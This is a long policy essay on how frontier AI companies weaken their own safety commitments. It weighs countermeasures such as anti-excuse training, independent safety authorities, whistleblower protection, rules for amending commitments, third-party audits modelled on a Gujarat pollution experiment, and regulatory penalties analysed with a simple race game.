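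If every relaxed rule counts as a neutralization, the theory can never be proved wrong, and even an honest change of mind is treated as a neutralization. The comparison therefore needs a rule that a company cannot amend by itself. The Seoul commitments, which all four companies signed, provide one. They allow a company to change its approach if it publishes the change and the reasons.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment in February 2026 broadly met that condition. xAI's removal of the honesty limit did not, because xAI gave no reason. An earlier change at Anthropic apparently did not meet it either. In October 2024, five months after Seoul, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the original sentence about pausing. The new version promised that the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed safeguards it did not yet have. Anthropic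 still committed to pausing training in some circumstances, but *Silent Revision* found no mention of the change in the company's account of that revision.

The objection therefore holds only for changes that a company announces and explains, although people who relied on the old promise may still have a fair complaint. Unexplained changes are the better place to look for neutralization, because the company still had a duty to explain them when it failed to do so. Even so, whoever wrote Anthropic's summary in 2024 may have overlooked the sentence.

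## Countermeasures inside the company

An AI company can make its safety commitments harder to erode without a rival's agreement or a new law. It can train staff to recognize excuses, punish breaches, take decisions about exceptions away from product managers, protect employees who report problems, and make its own rules slower to change. These measures mostly reduce opportunity and rationalization. Pressure is harder to reduce from inside, because no company can stop its competitors from launching.

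| Measure | Acts mainly on | What the main studies measured |
|---|---|---|
| Training against excuses | Rationalization | What employees said they would do |
| Honesty pledges | Rationalization | Actual cheating, in experiments |
| Enforced codes of conduct | Opportunity | A mixture of intentions and behaviour |
| Independent safety authority | Opportunity, and some pressure | Waivers and investigations at NASA |
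| Protected reporting | Opportunity | Real fraud cases and lawsuits |
| Rules for changing commitments | Opportunity | Nothing directly |

People often break rules they said they would follow, so a study of stated intentions is weaker evidence than a study of behavior.

### Training that answers common excuses

Ordinary compliance training explains a rule and the penalty for breaking it. Training against neutralization also names the excuses people use for breaking the rule and explains why those excuses fail. In 2013, Jordan Barlow and colleagues tested written messages that rebutted such excuses, using scenarios about password rules. These messages worked as well as warnings of punishment.

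*Don't Even Think About It!* (Barlow, Warkentin and colleagues, 2018) compared rebuttals with other kinds of message. Rebuttals strongly reduced people's intention to break a security policy, information about the policy reduced it weakly, and appeals to social norms had no effect. When the scenario suggested an excuse, only rebuttals worked. That last result is the most relevant to a company where someone has already suggested that the rule does not apply.

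In *Can Individuals' Neutralization Techniques Be Overcome?*, Siponen, Puhakainen and Vance (2020) tested the idea at the United Arab Emirates office of a multinational energy company. Of the office's 98 employees, 87 attended a 90-minute session where they learned the password policy and a memory trick for creating strong passwords. For 66 of them, the instructor also rebutted eight common excuses, and used the memory trick to answer the complaint that strong passwords take too long to create. The other 21 were the control group.

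Afterwards, the employees who had heard the rebuttals were less willing than the control group to accept five of the eight excuses. More of them also intended to use strong passwords, though Siponen and colleagues did not check anyone's actual password. The differences were modest, accounting for about 4% to 10% of the variation in people's answers, and the difference for one of the five excuses, denial of responsibility, would narrowly miss the usual standard for statistical significance on a two-sided test. Employees chose their own sessions to fit their schedules, so the groups may have differed in ways the questionnaire did not detect. The effects still seemed to hold three weeks later, but only 20 of the employees who had heard the rebuttals answered the follow-up, and the researchers did not survey the control group again.

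The three excuses that did not fall significantly were entitlement and two kinds of comparison with worse behaviour. AI companies also use comparison when they point to less careful rivals. The study was too small to show that such excuses resist training, but it gives no reason to expect training to weaken them.

No frontier developer is known to train its managers this way. Such training would have to allow for valid objections. An employee who calls a security rule unworkable may have found a bad rule, as Karnofsky believed he had at Anthropic, and a trainer who treats every objection as a rationalization will teach people to keep quiet. Staff who think a rule is wrong need a way to get it changed before a launch depends on the change.

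### Honesty pledges and a retracted study

A company could also ask executives to sign a declaration, before they fill in a release form, that everything they report in it will be true. In 2012 this idea looked well supported. Shu and colleagues reported that people cheated less when they signed an honesty statement at the top of a form instead of the bottom. Their evidence came from two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and data on 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Other researchers cited the paper hundreds of times, and governments tried to apply it.

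Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), working with all five of the original researchers, then failed to find the effect in six larger studies with 5,794 participants (*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*). One of the six repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people. They also noticed that the insurance customers who signed at the top had driven about 15,000 fewer miles than the others before the study began, although random assignment of so many people should have made the two groups nearly equal. In 2021 the blog Data Colada published evidence that the insurance data were fabricated, and the journal retracted the original paper.

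The original laboratory experiments had about 30 people in each condition. The control group in the password study had 21, and nobody appears to have repeated that study. A company that adopts anti-excuse training should therefore treat it as an experiment and check whether its managers' decisions change.

Pledges may still have some value. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty* tested 21 oaths by measuring the behaviour of 21,506 people in Britain and the United States in an online tax game played for real money. Ten of the oaths raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved tax evasion. However, a player who understates income knows that it is a lie, whereas a manager who has rationalized breaking a safety rule could sign a pledge sincerely.

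### Codes of conduct and their enforcement

A safety framework is a kind of code of conduct. In 2010 Jennifer Kish-Gephart and colleagues combined more than 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work. They found that people made fewer unethical choices where their organization enforced its code, but that merely having a code made no detectable difference after controlling for other features of the workplace. Their analysis included studies of both intentions and behaviour. Unexpectedly, several of the factors they examined predicted behaviour better than they predicted intentions, so the finding does not depend only on what people said they would do.

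*Good apples in good barrels* points out that the finding about enforcement rests on few studies. The paper also found that conscientious people respond more to enforcement. If this holds at AI companies, enforcement would least restrain the managers who care least about the rules.

xAI's honesty limit is a good example of a code without enforcement. The Future of Life Institute found that the company had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have penalized an executive for breaking its framework. Enforcement is difficult when the people who would impose the penalty also made the decision. A board could tie part of executives' pay to an outside finding that they had followed the framework, which would reduce the gain from a shortcut. It would also give them a reason to prefer a weaker framework, so the board would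 need to control amendments too.

### A safety authority outside the product schedule

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. As with Challenger, NASA had grown used to damage that its design rules did not allow, this time from insulating foam that came off during launch. The shuttle programme, which had to keep to the launch schedule, had also granted its own waivers, which are formal permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, said the programme "should not be deciding its own margins" (quoted by Warwick in FlightGlobal). The board (2003) recommended an independent engineering authority responsible for technical requirements "and all waivers to them".

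NASA placed the new authority in the chief engineer's office. In its report, posted on SpaceRef, the group that monitored NASA's return to flight considered this a real check because the authority did not share the programme's budget or schedule pressure. The investigators wanted managers to regularly make sure that any extra risk taken to meet a deadline was "recognized, understood, and acceptable", as quoted by Spaceflight Now.

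The clearest measurable result was a drop in waivers. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* reports that a two-year review cut the number in force from nearly 6,000 to about 500. This left managers with far fewer known problems to track, but a count of waivers does not measure danger. The accident record can't show whether the shuttle became safer either. The shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, and no crew died. But it had lost two crews in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 more safely even if NASA had changed nothing.

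Some members of the monitoring group wrote that much of NASA's workforce "got it" but that poor leadership had made the return to flight slower and more expensive than necessary (SpaceRef).

Two decades later, NASA had a similar problem with Starliner, a Boeing capsule that carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024. Its thrusters malfunctioned, and NASA brought the capsule home empty. The astronauts, who had expected to stay for one or two weeks, returned on another spacecraft in March 2025. Michigan Public (2026) reported that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, considered "decision making and leadership" at both Boeing and NASA the most troubling failure. The investigators described the leadership as "overly risk-tolerant", and Isaacman blamed repeated launch attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". NASA classified the flight as a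 Type A mishap, its most serious category, and SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* reported that managers would be replaced. Schedule pressure can therefore still affect decisions even when an independent authority has formally existed for twenty years.

At an AI company, such an authority would set the thresholds, decide how long tests should take, and rule on every exception. It would have its own budget, and its head would not answer to anyone responsible for a launch date. If OpenAI had worked this way in 2024, the testers of GPT-4o would have decided when the model could launch. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no such power. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI stop allowing its leaders to override the group, and that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer. It found no evidence of a meaningful safety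 team at xAI.

A veto would not have changed the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, because by OpenAI's account the advisory group agreed with the leadership. Independence is also harder to achieve at an AI company than at NASA, because most employees of an AI company, including its safety staff, own shares that rise in value when its products succeed.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and Long-Term Benefit Trust

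Anthropic has divided these duties between an insider and a group of outsiders. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy and approves decisions about models, has much of the authority that the Columbia investigators wanted to take away from the shuttle programme. But in October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and its chief scientist, who was also responsible for improving the models. Sixteen months later, in TIME, Kaplan defended the end of the pause commitment.

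According to Fortune's October 2026 account of Anthropic's share filing, the trustees of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of its board and are not allowed to own Anthropic shares directly. This gives them less direct financial interest in the company. Anthropic requires its strictest internal approval, from both the Trust and the board, for any Risk Report that relies on the argument that most resembles an excuse: that Anthropic's model adds little to the danger from other companies' models.

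This approval has two weaknesses. Anthropic's managers write the report, so they can avoid the requirement by justifying the decision on other grounds. The trustees also depend largely on the company for information, although they can now ask for an outside review. There is no public record of the Trust rejecting a report. This could mean the reports were sound, managers revised weak ones before submitting them, or the Trust is reluctant to object.

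### Protected reporting by employees

Employees are often the first to know that a company has broken a rule. OpenAI's directors learned about the unapproved test of GPT-4 in India from an employee they met in a hallway. A reporting system makes directors less dependent on such chance encounters, and managers who expect colleagues to report a breach have less opportunity to hide one.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. The study covers real cases, but nearly all were settled without an admission of guilt, and it omits frauds that nobody discovered.

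Money seems to have made a large difference. In health care, where companies often bill the government, employees exposed 41% of the fraud cases, compared with 14% in other industries. American law gives people who report fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money recovered, and the successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average. But among employees who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress, or had been given significantly different duties. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the legal protection Congress gave corporate whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect, though their data covered only about its first two years.

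Rewards for whistleblowers may also prevent fraud. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes research by Heemin Lee, who compared companies subject to state reward laws with others and concluded that the laws can help deter fraud.

Most whistleblowing reports never leave the company. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. A company whose use of its reporting system was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements, according to NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*. NAVEX sells such systems, so it has an interest in the result. Heavier use was not associated with more complaints to regulators. *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive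 Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) argued that a large number of internal reports indicates that management is trying to deal with problems early. That is plausible, but well-run companies might both encourage reports and, for other reasons, avoid lawsuits.

AI companies' whistleblowing policies vary widely. GovAI notes that Anthropic lets staff report suspected violations of its policy anonymously. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but said Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticize the company. It recommended that DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each establish and publicize a whistleblower policy. For governance and accountability, which includes whistleblowing, it gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and xAI an F. It graded the companies before OpenAI fired three safety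 researchers in the autumn. Even if OpenAI had good reason to fire them, employees who now fear speaking up are unlikely to trust a reporting channel.

California's SB 53 gives some of these employees legal protection. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff who report a serious danger or a violation of the law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But it covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who notices a skipped test may not qualify. The law also offers no reward for reporting. And an employee who reports a breach of a voluntary promise may have to show that the breach created a serious danger or misled the public.

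### Rules for changing a commitment

Reporting and enforcement do little when the company can simply change the rule. A company can limit its own freedom to do that with provisions such as these:

- An edit or a new interpretation counts as a weakening if it allows something that the company previously ruled out.
- The company publishes a redline, which marks every difference between the old and new wording, and gives written reasons for each weakening.
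- The board votes on the change after reading a separate opinion from the head of safety.
- The weaker rule takes effect 60 days after publication and never applies to a model that is already in testing.
- The company can change these provisions only by the same procedure.

Stricter rules can take effect immediately. Nobody has tested whether such provisions reduce erosion at AI companies. The case for them rests on how companies behave without them. *Silent Revision* found that developers often don't mention weakened promises when they describe a revision. A redline, which marks every change to the text, would make those omissions much harder.

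Existing rules require little or no advance notice when a developer changes its safety policy. The Seoul commitments set no notice period. SB 53 gives large developers 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and a justification, so a model could already be on sale before the public sees either. In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect and to keep a log of them, but one day's notice would have satisfied that promise.

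### A release decision under such a rule

A hypothetical company has committed in its framework to 28 days of outside testing before it releases any model rated High for hacking. On 2 March its new model receives that rating and the outside testers start work. The company has planned to launch on 16 March, and a rival is expected to launch on 18 March. The head of product proposes releasing on time, arguing that the 28 days were meant only for models that can act alone for long periods.

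1. The head of safety looks up how the company has applied the rule before. The previous October, it gave a less autonomous model the full 28 days. The proposal would allow something the company had ruled out, so it counts as a weakening.
2. The head of product has to write down the reasons. One is that a model which loses track of long tasks is less dangerous, and outside experts can check that. The other is the rival's launch, which has nothing to do with the risk.
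3. The board reads both opinions and, on 10 March, approves the narrower rule. The company publishes the redline and the reasons the same day.
4. The new rule takes effect on 9 May and covers only models that enter testing after that date. The current model still needs its 28 days, so the company can release it on 30 March at the earliest, two weeks late.

The procedure made the new interpretation useless for this launch, which removed the main reason to adopt it in a hurry. It did not require the board to be brave or the head of product to be honest. If the argument about autonomy is sound, the company still benefits from it with later models. The delay loses the company two weeks of sales, and the two weeks of testing may prove unnecessary.

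The same company could avoid the procedure in several ways. Staff under pressure could rate the model just below High, so the 28 days would never start. The company could give the testers a weak version of the model, or too little access to find anything. Managers could release the model on 16 March without mentioning the rule, as xAI apparently did with Grok 4 Fast, and then only an employee's report or an outside audit would reveal the breach. The company could also plan ahead and weaken the rule in December, long before any model needs it.

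The procedure would clearly have applied to five of the 14 erosion cases compared earlier: the four in which a company changed its text, and OpenAI's rereading of its misalignment rule. It might also have covered Google's use of "experimental". The procedure would have kept OpenAI from applying the narrower reading to GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic from applying its new security footnote to Claude Opus 4 eight days after adding it. xAI would have had to give a reason for dropping its honesty limit. Anthropic could still have withdrawn its pause commitment, but the employees who had told Habryka they were ready to pause would have had two months to argue against the withdrawal.

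## Outside auditors, penalties and rules that bind competitors

A strict internal rule puts the company that keeps it at a disadvantage to rivals that don't have one. The hypothetical developer that waited for its 28 days of testing launched 12 days after its rival, and if that happened at every release, its board would eventually face calls to weaken the procedure. Outsiders can help by finding and punishing breaches, or by applying the same rule to rivals. Neither approach has much of a track record in AI, so most of the evidence comes from pollution control and research on corporate crime.

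### Who chose and paid the auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause heavy pollution must submit an environmental audit every year. The auditors need relevant degrees and a certificate that the regulator renews every two years. They can audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories agreed that the reports were unreliable.

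*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested a reform with the state's pollution regulator. The experiment covered 473 factories, most in textiles, and put a random half under new rules.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
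| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Rechecks of the auditor's work | None that affected the auditor | A random 20% of visits, unannounced |
| Higher pay for accuracy | No | Yes, in the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

The researchers' policy report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), shows that under the usual system, 73% of auditors' readings for particles in boiler smoke fell just below the legal limit, but independent rechecks put only 19% there. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors who charged much less had probably skipped some measurements. Many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because they could not do accurate work at a profit. Competition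 had lowered the quality of the audits, much as it can weaken an AI developer's safeguards.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the reform did not work by bringing in more honest people. The factories then cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties.

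Another part of the experiment, with about 960 factories, raised the number of government inspections from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. The regulator cited the factories it inspected more often for more than twice as many violations, but did not impose significantly more of the costly penalties, such as closure. In preliminary results, pollution did not fall significantly, but the estimated fall was about half that from the audit reform, so more inspections may have helped a little.

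The audit reform combined random assignment, central payment, rechecks and bonuses, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

### When penalties and self-regulation work

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies of efforts to deter corporate crime. Neither new laws nor punishments significantly reduced offending by companies when used alone. Regulatory policies did, though not in every type of study. They looked most promising when they combined consistent inspections with cooperation or education. Only mixtures of several measures worked consistently for both companies and individuals.

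The underlying studies are uneven and define corporate crime in different ways. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which also published the Gujarat policy report, rates confidence in the review as "low" in its rule-of-law evidence map. John Braithwaite, whose theory of regulation the review supports, praised its thoroughness but acknowledged the limits of most of the studies (Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*).

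In 2010 Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when companies keep their promises to police themselves. Their sample was American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

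### How far the evidence applies to AI

Gujarat's auditors measured pollutants that had numerical limits and standard laboratory tests, so a recheck a few days later could expose a false report. Many judgments in AI safety have no such test. For example, researchers who had seen the same data disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its AI research threshold. A bonus for accuracy would be hard to award when nobody knows the right answer, and auditors might start to agree with whoever did the rechecks.

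Other questions about AI companies are much easier to answer. An auditor with access to the records could have found out how much computing power the Superalignment team received, whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the Deployment Safety Board, and when Google finished its tests of Deep Think. The Gujarat evidence applies best to questions like these, because the answers don't depend on unsettled science.

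Random assignment also needs enough auditors. In Gujarat, more audit firms applied than the reformed system could use. AI has few suitable reviewers, as Karnofsky noted. A central fund could still pay the few who exist, so that none depended on pleasing one client.

Corporate crime researchers assume that a law defines the offence and an agency looks for it. The rules that AI companies break are mostly their own, and no agency inspects the companies regularly. Short and Toffel's study is closer to the AI case because the facilities had made their own promises, but regulators were already inspecting them and could measure whether compliance improved. Their finding about competitors supports the view that a company keeps its promises more reliably when its rivals are under scrutiny too.

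### Laws that require companies to follow their own frameworks

Gallagher explains that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI puts similar obligations on companies that sign it. Illinois passed its own transparency law, SB 315, in early 2026. The state laws give the companies' frameworks legal force but let the companies decide most of the content. Gallagher also points out that there is no mechanism for independently verifying that a company followed its framework.

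The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. The EU's AI Act, which the code helps companies comply with, allows much larger fines on developers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A law that requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks can reward them for promising less. Suppose two developers each test a model for 25 days. One promised 28 days in its framework, and the other promised "appropriate" testing. Only the first has broken the law, so its lawyers will probably advise it to promise "appropriate" testing next time.

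Larger fines would make this worse unless the law also set minimum content. If the fine for those three missing days rose from $1 million to $1 billion, the company that had promised 28 days would have a stronger reason to delete the number, while the other company would have no more reason to test than before. Independent audits don't solve the problem either. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its Frontier Compliance Framework, because the framework defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

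Companies have only a moderate incentive to write thin frameworks. They also use frameworks to reassure customers and attract staff, and a $1 million fine is too small to influence them much by itself. But an official finding that a company broke the law would probably hurt it more than the fine, and a company that makes vague promises can avoid both.

### The September calls for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four rival developers endorsed slower development within nine hours. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. New York time, and an hour later Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Hassabis called the essay's direction correct but said the details needed work.

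This fits the race explanation, but it is also what a company might say to avoid harsher rules. Elections were seven weeks away, members of Congress wanted to act, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to outlaw the most advanced AI. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture" "or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture here means getting rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain.

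Anthropic later did some of what Sacks had demanded by delaying its next model. But the four leaders could easily support a slower pace in general terms, because none of them had to say how much slower or who would check that they had slowed down.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now runs xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

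It originally had no deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- by 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls;
- by 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

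The accord sets no deadline for the audits. The companies hire their own auditors, as in Gujarat's usual system rather than the reformed one. The six companies could avoid much of this conflict of interest by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. They would also need to agree on what the auditors should measure, since each company has its own internal standards.

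Even so, the accord goes further than the White House commitments of 2023, which included outside testing but not an auditor or board review. The administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### Embedded evaluators, waiting periods and a standards body

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws such as SB 53 were no longer enough. He proposed regulating the most powerful models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with mandatory testing before release. Testers would look for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Either a government agency or private organizations licensed and inspected by the government could do the testing.

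His November proposals, listed in Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, go further. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally. The government could block training and internal use as well as public release. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. The law would also limit how fast models improve, both across the industry and when companies use AI to build better AI. It could do this through a waiting period, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the next one.

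Evaluators embedded in an AI company could uncover problems that an annual audit would miss. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks for the same reason. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. An evaluator at OpenAI in 2024 would have seen the company squeeze its tests of GPT-4o into a week. But an evaluator who spends years among a company's staff may adopt their views, and one whom the company can remove has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

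Anthropic promised in September to admit evaluators and has since begun working with some (Amodei). It also adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. The company took both steps voluntarily, so it can reverse them. Amodei wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company's defection could put the public at risk.

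Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the talks followed a July essay in which Hassabis proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organization that oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers generally have to belong to it, and it can fine or expel them. An AI body without such powers would depend on voluntary cooperation.

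Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wanted measurement standards, a way to report failed tests to people outside the company, and a duty to fix the problems. The Gujarat inspections support her view, because finding more violations did little when few costly penalties followed.

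OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill whose September version would have required embedded evaluators. The revised bill would let a federal regulator block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

### How a penalty changes the race

In the earlier race game, relaxing a safeguard raised a company's payoff by 1 whatever its rival did, so both relaxed and earned 1 each instead of 5. Now suppose a regulator catches every company that relaxes and penalizes each one by 2.

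| | B keeps | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A relaxes | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

If B keeps the safeguard, A gets 5 by keeping it and 4 by relaxing it. If B relaxes it, A gets 0 by keeping it and −1 by relaxing it. A now does better by keeping the safeguard whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore keep it and earn 5 each, and neither pays the penalty.

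A less reliable auditor requires a larger penalty. If the regulator catches a share *p* of breaches, a penalty *F* works only when *p* × *F* is greater than 1. The penalty must be above 1.25 if an honest auditor catches 80% of breaches, but above 5 if the auditor depends on the company's fees and reports only 20% of breaches.

By this measure, current fines range from negligible to large enough to deter a breach. If the whole market is worth $1 billion, each point in the game is worth $100 million. A $1 million fine then reduces the payoff for relaxing from 6 to 5.99, which is too little to change a developer's choice. The maximum fine of 3% on revenue of $20 billion would be $600 million, or 6 points, and would deter a breach even if the regulator caught only one in five. However, regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the same fine would be less effective in a larger market.

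The power to block releases changes the companies' payoffs without a fine. If only one company relaxes its commitments, it gains 3 by launching first. That gain disappears if the government keeps the company's model off the market until the company finishes the tests.

The penalty has to cover both companies. If it covers only A, A keeps the safeguard and gets 0, while B relaxes its own and gets 6. A would get 1 with no rule. A company that makes a one-sided promise is in a similar position.

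When companies release models year after year, embedded evaluators could also help by letting rivals see one another's safeguards. But Amodei cautions that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support, probably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

### The case against binding rules

The policy writer Dean Ball has defended SB 53's lack of detailed requirements as arguably a strength. According to Gallagher, Ball thinks AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists rather than technocrats should take the lead.

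The companies' record gives Ball some support. xAI's limit on lying was precise but a poor measure of the danger it was supposed to address. If California had written that limit into law in 2025, every developer might have had to meet it, and changing it would have required another vote. Anthropic's tests of biological knowledge also stopped being informative as its models improved. Amodei similarly argued that legislation in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He has changed his mind because he thinks the dangers are now clear.

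Gallagher answers Ball by separating the people who write the technical rules from the companies that must follow them. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, an expert nonprofit supervised by a federal regulator, writes American accounting rules instead of Congress or the companies. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder, have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. This would meet Ball's objection to legislators writing technical standards. But if developers could choose among these bodies, the most lenient one might win the most business, as happened with Gujarat's auditors. To prevent this, the government would have to assign the bodies to developers or check the bodies' work.

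Foreign competition is a more serious objection. An American law cannot bind a Chinese developer, and Sacks and others argue that slowing down would let China catch up. In the game, the rule would then cover A but not B. Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, and wants tighter export controls on chips to preserve that lead. The argument is weaker against small requirements, such as publishing a report on time or paying auditors from a common fund, because these would hardly affect a company's position against Chinese competitors.

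Binding rules can also entrench the companies that helped to write them. A large developer can hire evaluators and lawyers, and withstand a six-week delay, more easily than a start-up can. Amodei's June proposal would exempt models below a threshold of computing power, which would spare small companies these burdens until they try to build frontier models.

A government that can block a model's release might use that power for other purposes. In a dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic, officials with a general power to stop releases could threaten to hold up the next model until the company gave in. Amodei would limit the power to specified dangers and require a well-defined administrative process. A right to appeal to a court would add protection, but a thorough appeal takes time, and a company that expects to lose weeks in court may give in even if it is likely to win.
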